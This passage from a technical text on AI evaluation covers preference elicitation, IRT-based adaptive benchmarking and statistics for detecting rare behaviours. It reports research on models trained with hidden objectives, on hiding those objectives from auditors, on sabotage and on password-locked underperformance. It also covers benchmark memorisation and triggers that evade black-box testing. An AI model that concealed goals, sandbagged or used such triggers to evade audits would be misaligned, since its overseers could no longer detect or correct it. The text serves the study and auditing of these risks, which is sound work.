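An evaluator can also ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers. The Bradley–Terry formula then assigns each outcome a utility, a number that plays the same role as a reward. The model chooses between these outcomes, whereas it did not choose between the replies that Bou and colleagues compared. However, it may give the answer it expects the evaluator to approve.

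The number of comparisons is manageable. With 100 outcomes, there are 99 unknown utilities, because adding the same amount to every utility changes no choice. There are 4,950 possible pairs and slightly fewer than 2⁵²⁵ ways to order the outcomes, so even if every answer is consistent, no method is guaranteed to find the right order with fewer than 525 comparisons.

It is harder to tell whether the answers reflect the outcomes at all. If a model always picks the first option in a question and the evaluator lists each pair in alphabetical order, the fitted utilities will fall from A to Z and predict every answer. Asking each question in both orders would show that the model picks each outcome half the time, and so has no preference between them.

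Reversing the order cancels that bias, but there is no similar fix for wording in general. If a model prefers one outcome when the question is formal and the other when it is casual, pooling the answers can make it look indifferent, as it did for the mouse that wanted different chambers in the morning and the afternoon.

Inferred rewards can also depend on wording. When Joselowitz and colleagues rearranged sentences without changing their meaning, the scores from their better reward functions usually kept the same sign but changed in size. An evaluator who uses such scores to say how much more a model values one thing than another would need to check that the ratio holds when sentences are reworded.

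### Searching for objectives that someone planted

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The auditors have no list of candidate rewards, so this is more like a real investigation than the reconstruction studies are. But the answer is known, so someone can score the result.

In an early example from 2025 by Marks and co-authors, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward (summarised in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human teams can't repeat such an exercise because they already know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI agents as auditors. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* held hundreds of conversations with each test model and uncovered seven of ten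 planted behaviours.

AuditBench makes the comparison more systematic. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring one country's interests or opposing AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or fictional documents describing it. They then trained the models, again in two ways, not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool.

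| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts, with the first words of the reply already written | 51.6% |
| Records of automated conversations, mostly about high-stakes sabotage | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's activations intended to make it honest | 22.3% |

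A second AI model wrote the varied inputs for the three best tools. When the investigator wrote its own inputs for the same three techniques, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. It often used the techniques poorly, and it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The improvement came from the variety of the probes as much as from the technique.

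Changing an unsuitable test works better than repeating it. In one set of models, the investigator found the opposition to AI regulation by chatting with them in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 of 16 when it used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. If these rates held and the runs were independent, the investigator would need 47 chat runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, but only two runs with the oracle. The 47 chat runs would also produce 470 guesses, with nothing to show which was right.

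Some behaviours appear only under conditions an auditor would not think to try. One model with a planted behaviour gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to vary. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

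Access to a model's internals gave only a limited advantage. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training had explicitly penalised confessions, the same kinds of tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Across all tools, success averaged 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest, where no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points.

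The audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) had a better result. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so they were easier to identify than the models in AuditBench.

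It is uncertain how well such results carry over to objectives that nobody planted, partly because planting an objective affects the audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to recommend buying a car. The training also reduced their chat quality to 86% of the original model's and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original's.

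Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again by a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, tended to help more in recovering the rules of models whose general abilities improved more under this method. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

Planting an objective can also make an audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, whereas an objective that emerged from ordinary training might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

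The models in AuditBench still have any quirks the original model had before others were planted. A related weakness of the scoring is that a run counts as a failure if the investigator reports only an original quirk, although an auditor of a real model would want to know about it.

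## How many test items it takes to estimate a capability

Measuring how well a model writes code is easier than finding a hidden objective. A single number may describe the capability, and earlier models' answers show how hard each question is. When both are true, a few dozen well-chosen questions are often enough. The usual method is item response theory (IRT), where an item is one question or task. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and admissions tests such as the GRE still use it.

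### The response curve

IRT supplies an observation rule. In its most common form, the probability that a system answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the system's ability, the hidden number the evaluator wants to know.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.
- a is the item's discrimination, which controls how steeply the curve rises. A system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 88% of the time if a = 2.

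The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every item the same discrimination. A more complicated version accounts for lucky guesses by setting a minimum probability of a correct answer, such as 25% on a question with four options.

As with rewards, the answers don't determine the zero point or scale of ability. Researchers therefore choose them, usually so that the tested systems have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above that group's average.

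### Easy items and matched items

How much an item reveals depends on how close its difficulty is to the system's ability. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for the curve above is

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is largest when P, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%. Information adds up across items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated ability, is roughly one over the square root of the total information.

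Suppose a system has an ability of 1 and every item has a discrimination of 2. Before the test, the evaluator knows only that abilities have a standard deviation of 1, which counts as one unit of information.

| Item's difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Standard error after one item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (matched) | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 24 |
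| 0 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.84 | 58 |
| −1 (easy) | 98% | 0.07 | 0.97 | 340 |

A correct answer to the easy item barely distinguishes the system from one with an ability of 2, because both would nearly always answer it correctly. A wrong answer would be informative, but the system gives one less than 2% of the time. An item with a difficulty of 3 is just as uninformative, because the system would nearly always fail it.

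### Choosing the next item

The evaluator doesn't know the ability before the test starts, so they can't pick the items that match it in advance. An adaptive test finds those items by using earlier answers to choose each new one.

1. Start with an estimate of 0, the average ability.
2. Give the system the unused item with the most information at the current estimate. If all items have the same discrimination, this is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate.
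3. Update the estimate and its standard error.
4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

With the same discrimination and starting uncertainty as before, the first four items might go as follows.

| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.62 | 0.53 |
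| 4 | 0.6 | Right | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The procedure resembles the binary search over gambles, except that these answers are noisy. Each answer therefore shifts the estimate instead of excluding half the range, and later items can correct the error from an unlucky answer.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind called ATLAS. It picks at random among the five most informative items to avoid relying too heavily on one type of question. In its strictest setting, it stops when the standard error falls to 0.1, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

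### Comparison with a plain average

Without IRT, an evaluator can give the system n random items and report the share it gets right. If the true share is p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a system that gets half of a benchmark right, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 25 items, 5 points with 100 and 1 point with 2,500. The average error is about 0.8 times as large, because small errors are more common than big ones. The size of the full benchmark hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of it.

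Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, compared the methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. He used the recorded results of 166 coding agents, estimated the difficulty of each task from four fifths of them, and simulated short tests of the rest. With 25 tasks, the average error in an agent's full score was:

- 7.0 points for the plain average of random tasks
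- 4.8 points for random tasks scored with IRT
- 3.2 points for adaptively chosen tasks scored with IRT

More than half of the improvement came from knowing how difficult each task was. If a random sample contains too many easy tasks, the plain average is too high, whereas IRT adjusts for their difficulty. A plain average would need about 100 of the 500 tasks to match the adaptive test.

The advantage shrinks as the test gets longer. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used a model's answers to a few items from a task to predict its score on further items. They compared their method with an average pulled towards earlier models' scores, which is more reliable than a plain average when there are few items.

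| Items answered | Average error with IRT and chosen items | Average error with the adjusted average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 points | 15.2 points |
| 8 | 6.4 points | 10.6 points |
| 32 | 4.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 128 | 3.4 points | 4.1 points |

### Sixteen items for 112 tasks

In their main experiment, Krumdick and colleagues collected answers from 65 language models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks, ranging from school mathematics to programming. They used the answers from 55 models to calibrate the items, which means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination. Then they tested the other ten models, and repeated this with 20 random divisions of the models.

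Each new model answered adaptively chosen items from some tasks, and the program predicted its scores on 112 other tasks. After 16 items, the average error was below 7 percentage points. A plain average can't make these predictions, because it requires at least one item from every task.

With 128 items, the average error was still between 5 and 6 points. Some of this error was unavoidable, because each score was an average over 128 items, and chance alone can move such an average by up to about 3.5 points. The rest presumably comes from strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks that a few general abilities don't capture.

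Counting items can also be misleading, because some use 60 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as others. When the program chose items by information per token, it took 22,000 tokens to bring the error down to 7 points, compared with 141,000 before.

ATLAS works on one benchmark at a time, and its main benefit is a shorter test rather than a more accurate score. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, it used an average of 41 items out of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. When Li and colleagues converted the estimates back into percentages of correct answers, the gap was much smaller, with an average error of 2.0 points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random items. On another benchmark, TruthfulQA, the 100 random items did slightly better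 than ATLAS by this measure, though ATLAS used only 48.

The same approach works for safety tests, where the "ability" is a tendency to behave in ways that score well on the benchmark. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks to 192 models. They calibrated the items on three quarters of the models and tested the predictions on the rest. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items, or 1 to 3% of each benchmark, predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight.

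They also looked for latent factors, hidden quantities that explain why models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor, ranked new models in much the same order as the full set of benchmarks did.

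### Why so few items are enough

Most of the unknowns can be estimated from earlier models' answers. With 192 models and 5,255 items, the response curves have one unknown per model and two per item, or about 10,700 in total, and there are roughly a million answers to estimate them from. This is like bundle adjustment, in which the cameras and the points are all unknown. Once the items are calibrated, a new model adds only one unknown. This is like calibrating a camera with a checkerboard, where the corners are known and only the camera has to be estimated.

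Estimating a single number takes little information. If abilities range from −3 to 3 and the evaluator wants to estimate an ability to within 0.2, there are only 15 ranges to distinguish, so four error-free yes-or-no answers would be enough. The reward function with 100 states needed at least 554 answers. Noise raises the number needed for the ability from four to a few dozen, which is still far below the hundreds.

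In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) rank models using about 2% of a benchmark's items. The method requires an initial calibration, and they estimate that the savings make up for this extra work only after about 70 model evaluations, so an evaluator with a new benchmark and a single system to test saves nothing.

The other reason is that models that do well at one task tend to do well at others. In the data from Krumdick and colleagues, one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, and their program described each model with three numbers. Assumption 3, that the hidden model has few unknowns, therefore holds approximately. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses the same correlation to predict the benchmark scores of newly released models from those of older ones. Adding a few of the new model's own scores improved the predictions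 more than adding more older models did.

But this describes the models developers have built so far, most of which learned from similar data by similar methods. IRT does not guarantee that it will hold for other models. If a developer trained a model mainly on chemistry, a test that inferred its chemistry skill from its general ability would underestimate that skill.

A good ability estimate also does not determine how a model will respond to a particular prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test could not distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in a typical pair still got different results on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

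### Unreliable calibration

Human examinations usually have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions. AI benchmarks reverse this, with thousands of questions and often only a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined the consequences in 18,000 simulated conditions, where they knew the true abilities and difficulties. Classical estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut cites their finding that 30 test-takers are too few to estimate item parameters well, and follows their advice to check a fitted statistical model by simulating data from it.

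Errors in estimating discrimination are a particular problem because an adaptive test selects the items with the highest estimates, and some of those are high only by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. On one benchmark, the discrimination of those items in the second half was only 28% of the first-half estimate. A prior that favoured moderate values raised this to 68%. Overestimating discrimination makes the standard error too small, so the test stops too early.

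Calibrating a test on many models doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on data from more than 3,000 models, yet its average error on HellaSwag was about twice what a standard error of 0.1 would imply. Part of the difference may arise because they used different estimation methods for the short and full tests, but the response curves may also fit imperfectly. Many models on public leaderboards are also near copies of one another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found only 50 combinations of model family and size among its initial 1,000 models. It treats the repetition as harmless for estimating the items, but an item may still behave differently for a model family outside the sample.

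### Systems stronger than those used for calibration

A new frontier model is often more capable than every model used to calibrate the items. If its ability is two units above the hardest items, each of those items gives 0.07 units of information in the earlier example, and the evaluator again needs 340 items instead of 24. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) warn against using a selected set of items on models much better or worse than those that guided the selection. Their own method tends to underestimate the scores of the strongest models and overestimate those of the weakest.

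Adding harder items helps only if someone knows how hard they are. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* studied a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions whose estimated difficulties went up to 7.12, although no model's ability exceeded 3.14. A question that nearly every model fails may be extremely hard, or its official answer may be wrong. Earlier models' answers therefore provide the least information about the items needed to measure a stronger system.

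*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that IRT cannot predict performance on a completely new item, because the item was not included when the parameters were estimated. The 112 tasks in the earlier experiment were new to the ten test models, but the other 55 models had already answered them.

### Items that the system has seen before

Benchmark questions often end up in training data, and a model can memorise the answers. The observation rule then no longer holds, because the item is much easier for that model than its calibrated difficulty implies.

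Suppose a model has memorised 30% of the items at every level of difficulty. An adaptive test settles at the difficulty where the model gets half the items right. Because the model always gets the memorised items right, it reaches half by getting only 29% of the others right. If the items have a discrimination of 2, the ability estimate is then 0.46 too high. A longer test reduces the standard error but not this bias, just as averaging more frames did not remove the effect of lens distortion.

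An improbable pattern of answers can be a warning sign. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculate how improbable a set of answers would be for a system with the estimated ability, mainly to look for models that deliberately underperform. Failing easy items but passing much harder ones is improbable, and in human exams it can indicate cheating. The check is unlikely to detect memorisation that has affected every item about equally, because the answers then look like those of a more capable model.

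### A precise score for the wrong thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. An evaluator can estimate a benchmark score to within one point and still know little about the capability behind it.

Two of the safety benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Since most of the eight benchmarks reward refusals, a model could raise its average "safety" score by refusing more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their short tests reproduce the full benchmarks' results, but that doesn't show that the benchmarks predict safety in deployment. They treat the names of their three factors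 as summaries of which benchmarks correlate, not as validated properties.

Even the meaning of "ability" depends on the statistical model. Li and colleagues describe two AI models that each answered 83.3% of the questions on one benchmark correctly but received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first did better on the harder questions. The Rasch model would have given both the same estimate, because it uses only the number of correct answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, argues that IRT and average accuracy define capability differently and that evaluators who don't state their definition risk misinterpreting the results.

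Krumdick and colleagues judge their method by whether its scores predict performance on other tasks, which is a practical check. But most of their tasks are short and have clear right answers, and they acknowledge that long projects may require abilities these tasks don't measure.

Evaluators can look for problems more easily if they have the result of every item. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found significant and varied shortcomings. Bulut's data included an agent with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task as unsolved. He excluded that file and one other faulty file. Including both would have made one source of variation look more than five times as large.

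### What a failed task shows

A system that solves a problem it could not have guessed or memorised has the capability, but a failure shows only that it could not solve the problem with that prompt, those tools and that number of attempts. IRT treats every failure as evidence of lower ability, whatever the cause.

A coding agent's score can depend a lot on its scaffold, the program that gives the language model its prompts and tools and lets it try again. In Bulut's data, GPT-4o solved 26% of the SWE-bench tasks with one scaffold and 38 to 39% with two others. The difference is about four times the average error of a 25-task adaptive test. Giving the model all 500 tasks with the first scaffold would only have confirmed the 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with that first scaffold, so an evaluator can't find the best scaffold once and use it for every model.

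Bulut estimates that ability on such benchmarks depends much more on the model than on the scaffold, whereas the Stanford AIMS Lab describes performance as depending on the scaffold as much as on the model. Among agents whose models and scaffolds appeared in several combinations, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 14%, although the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2 to 39%. An evaluator who wants to rank models can therefore use one reasonable scaffold for all of them. But someone who needs to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task at all should be more worried by a difference of 12 points.

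Changing the prompt can have an even larger effect. In 2022, Jason Wei and co-authors at Google gave a model called PaLM a few worked examples that spelled out each step of the reasoning. Its score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%, with no change to the model. Anyone who had tested it only with ordinary prompts would have seriously underestimated its ability, however many problems they used.

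Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, can reveal capabilities that prompting alone does not. Ryan Greenblatt and co-authors tested this in 2024 with models they had trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore full performance without the password. When a model's capabilities are unknown, success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the model may have learned the skill from the new examples, though this is less likely the fewer examples it needs.

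An ability estimate from one setup is roughly a lower bound on what the model can do. More items make the estimate for that setup more precise, but only a better setup can show that the model is capable of more. An evaluator limited to 100 items may learn more by giving 25 under each of four setups than by giving all 100 under one.

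## How many probes it takes to find a rare behaviour

A few dozen questions can be enough to estimate how often a system succeeds, because no single answer affects the average much. Ruling out a rare behaviour takes far more. If a coding assistant deletes a user's files in one session out of 100,000, its average score is almost the same as that of an assistant that never does. An evaluator who knows the average to within a percentage point can't tell the two assistants apart.

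### The detection count

Suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction ε of the probes an evaluator might draw at random. One probe misses it with probability 1 − ε, and m independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. This is never more than exp(−εm), so to keep the chance of missing the behaviour below η, the evaluator needs about

m = ln(1/η)/ε

probes. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3.

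| How often the behaviour occurs | Probes for a 95% chance of seeing it | Probes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

By the same formula, an evaluator who runs n independent tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that is one in 1,000. Here, 95% confidence means that a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the rate were one in 1,000 or higher. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses would not appear in 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, but a system with a million uses a day would show it about once a day.

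Real audits need more probes than the formula suggests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI looked for new kinds of misalignment in about 700,000 ChatGPT replies after it released GPT-5.4. The audit found none, which by the 3/n rule would exclude rates above one in 230,000. But the researchers assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. Under these assumptions, a behaviour has to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average instead of three, which raises the threshold to about one in 35,000.

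Before a release, OpenAI replays old conversations with the new model and counts how often it misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

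The method works better for more common behaviours. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but one was 21 times too low. That forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have removed.

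### Repeating a prompt

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a safe reply once may produce a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

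A prompt that fails one time in ten passes three attempts in a row 73% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports no failures in three attempts for 81.7% of its combinations of prompt and model, and notes that three attempts cannot distinguish a robust prompt from one that fails occasionally.

But repeating the same prompts can't replace trying new ones, because failures cluster on a few prompts. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a model with a basic safety instruction answered each of 313 harmful requests 25 times. Of the 7,825 replies, 46 were failures, and all of them came from six requests. If some prompts nearly always fail and the rest never do, a test like this has only 313 independent probes. An evaluator who saw no failures in it could then use the 3/n rule to conclude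 only that fewer than about 1% of prompts are bad. Applying the rule to all 7,825 replies would give a limit of 0.04%, which is too low because the repeated replies are not independent.

### Triggers that are rare in tests

These counts assume that the tests resemble deployment. A trigger is an input feature that switches on behaviour absent elsewhere. Triggers may be much more common in deployment than in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

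Srivastava considers a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically unless the trigger is present. The evaluator draws test inputs at random, observes the results and estimates the average loss in deployment, where loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the evaluator uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
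- δ is the probability that a deployment input contains it.
- L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.
- m is the number of tests.

Suppose it snows on one in 10,000 test drives but on one in five customer drives. The unsafe car fails on half of snowy drives and never otherwise, while the safe car never fails. Then ε is 0.0001, δ is 0.2 and L is 0.5, so the unsafe car fails on 10% of customer drives.

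| Test drives | Chance that none has snow | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.1 points |

If none of the test drives has snow, both cars have perfect records. An evaluator who reports a failure rate of 0% is right about the safe car and wrong by ten points about the unsafe one. Reporting 5% is wrong by five points for either car, and no other answer has a smaller average error across the two. (This argument gives a minimum twice as large as Srivastava's, whose proof uses a more cautious step.)

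The theorem applies only to an evaluator who draws tests at random. An evaluator who thought of snow could test the car on a snowy road, where the unsafe car would have only a 3% chance of completing five drives without a failure.

### When choosing the probes doesn't help

Srivastava proves that choosing each prompt based on the replies so far does not help an evaluator find a trigger if the set of triggering inputs looks random. This differs from recovering a reward function, where choosing environments cleverly made the process much faster.

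Suppose a hotel has a million rooms, and alarms are hidden in 100 of them, chosen at random. An inspector opens the doors one at a time. Finding a room empty doesn't help the inspector work out which other rooms have alarms, so the next door has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding one, whether it is on the same corridor or a different floor.

Srivastava builds such a set with a hash function, a rule that gives each input a random-looking number. An input is a trigger if its number falls below ε. However the evaluator chooses m probes, the chance that any of them is a trigger is at most mε, and the expected error in the worst case is at least

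(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With ε = 0.0001, L = 1 and 1,000 probes, the error in the evaluator's estimate of the average loss can be as small as about 0.00002, because a random-looking set of triggers is about as rare in deployment as in testing. The 1,000 probes still have at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger, while a system with a million conversations a day would encounter about 100 triggers daily.

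Srivastava also proves, under standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions, that a model can behave unsafely throughout deployment even though no evaluator with realistic computing power could tell it apart from a safe model by its replies alone.

### Why one tracked point constrains the others

A lens can't have an exception like this, bending light correctly for every brick in a wall except one. Projection is smooth, so neighbouring bricks appear next to each other in the picture. It also depends on only a few numbers, which apply to every point in the frame. Once a solver has found those numbers from a handful of points, it can calculate where any other point in the scene should appear.

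A function that can assign a safe or unsafe reply to each prompt in any pattern has one unknown per prompt. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word prompts. Testing one prompt reveals the answer for that prompt and nothing about the others. After a billion safe replies, the feasible set still includes a function that is unsafe on every remaining prompt and one that is unsafe on none. The assumption that the hidden model has few unknowns fails here, and more probes can't make up for that unless the evaluator tests nearly every prompt.

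Trained language models do not treat every prompt as unrelated to the rest. If they did, they could not answer questions they had never seen, which they do all the time. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems describe worst cases and do not imply that typical models have such triggers. The proofs also assume that the model shows no sign of its unsafe behaviour when the trigger is absent. Real models can show signs without the trigger, as when the AuditBench model that treated Anthropic employees differently invented users who worked there.

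Many real triggers are also features that an evaluator can recognise. If a car skids on one snowy road, the evaluator has good reason to suspect other snowy roads. Srivastava lists existing defences that rely on similar regularities, such as triggering inputs that cluster in the model's internal activations or respond distinctively to small changes, but a hash-based trigger has neither property.

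But language models respond much less smoothly than cameras to small changes in input. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. An evaluator can therefore expect some connection between the replies to similar prompts, but can't treat a safe reply to one wording as good evidence about the reply to another.

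### Searching where failures are likely

If failures have some structure, an evaluator can look for them where they are most likely. Evaluators usually do this by red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that cause failures. Red-teaming can show that a failure exists, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that red-teamers can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

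Importance sampling uses replies from an altered model to estimate how often the original model behaves in a certain way. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered version does so half the time. Among 500 replies from the altered version, about 250 are harmful. If each of these is 5,000 times as probable under the altered version as under the original, the evaluator counts it as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply. The estimate is then 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. If the evaluator instead sampled 500 replies from the original model, there would be no harmful ones 95% of the time.

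Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs would make very small language models produce a particular token, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

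Angell and colleagues applied it to the harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it measures the risk of a prompt the evaluator already has but doesn't find the prompts that contain a trigger.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search over prompts using only the model's replies. They mainly study excessively long replies. Their program draws a batch of prompts, keeps those with the longest replies, and changes them slightly to produce a new batch whose replies all reach a set length. It then raises that length and repeats. If one in ten prompts in each batch reaches the next length, the probability of reaching the fourth is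 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations.

These probabilities apply to artificial prompts that the program assembles from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues use them to compare models, not to predict what users will see. The search also needs a behaviour that varies by degree, such as reply length, so that it can build on prompts that produce slightly longer replies. It gets no such guidance when a trigger has no effect until it is complete.

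Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling is also likely to return zero if no search can find an input that causes the behaviour. They therefore tried another method, extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding such an input. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. This probability can be measurable even if every reply so far has been safe. They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

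We can write the highest elicitation probability as 10⁻ˣ. Among the riskiest queries, each tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to multiply x by the same fraction. For example, if the highest probability is about one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries, x falls from 6 to 4, so the fraction is two thirds.

| Number of queries | x | Highest elicitation probability |
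|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set. They mostly studied specific outputs whose probabilities they could calculate directly from the model, because measuring a one-in-a-million risk by repeated sampling would take millions of replies.

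Forecasts of the highest misuse risk among 90,000 queries, based on only 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

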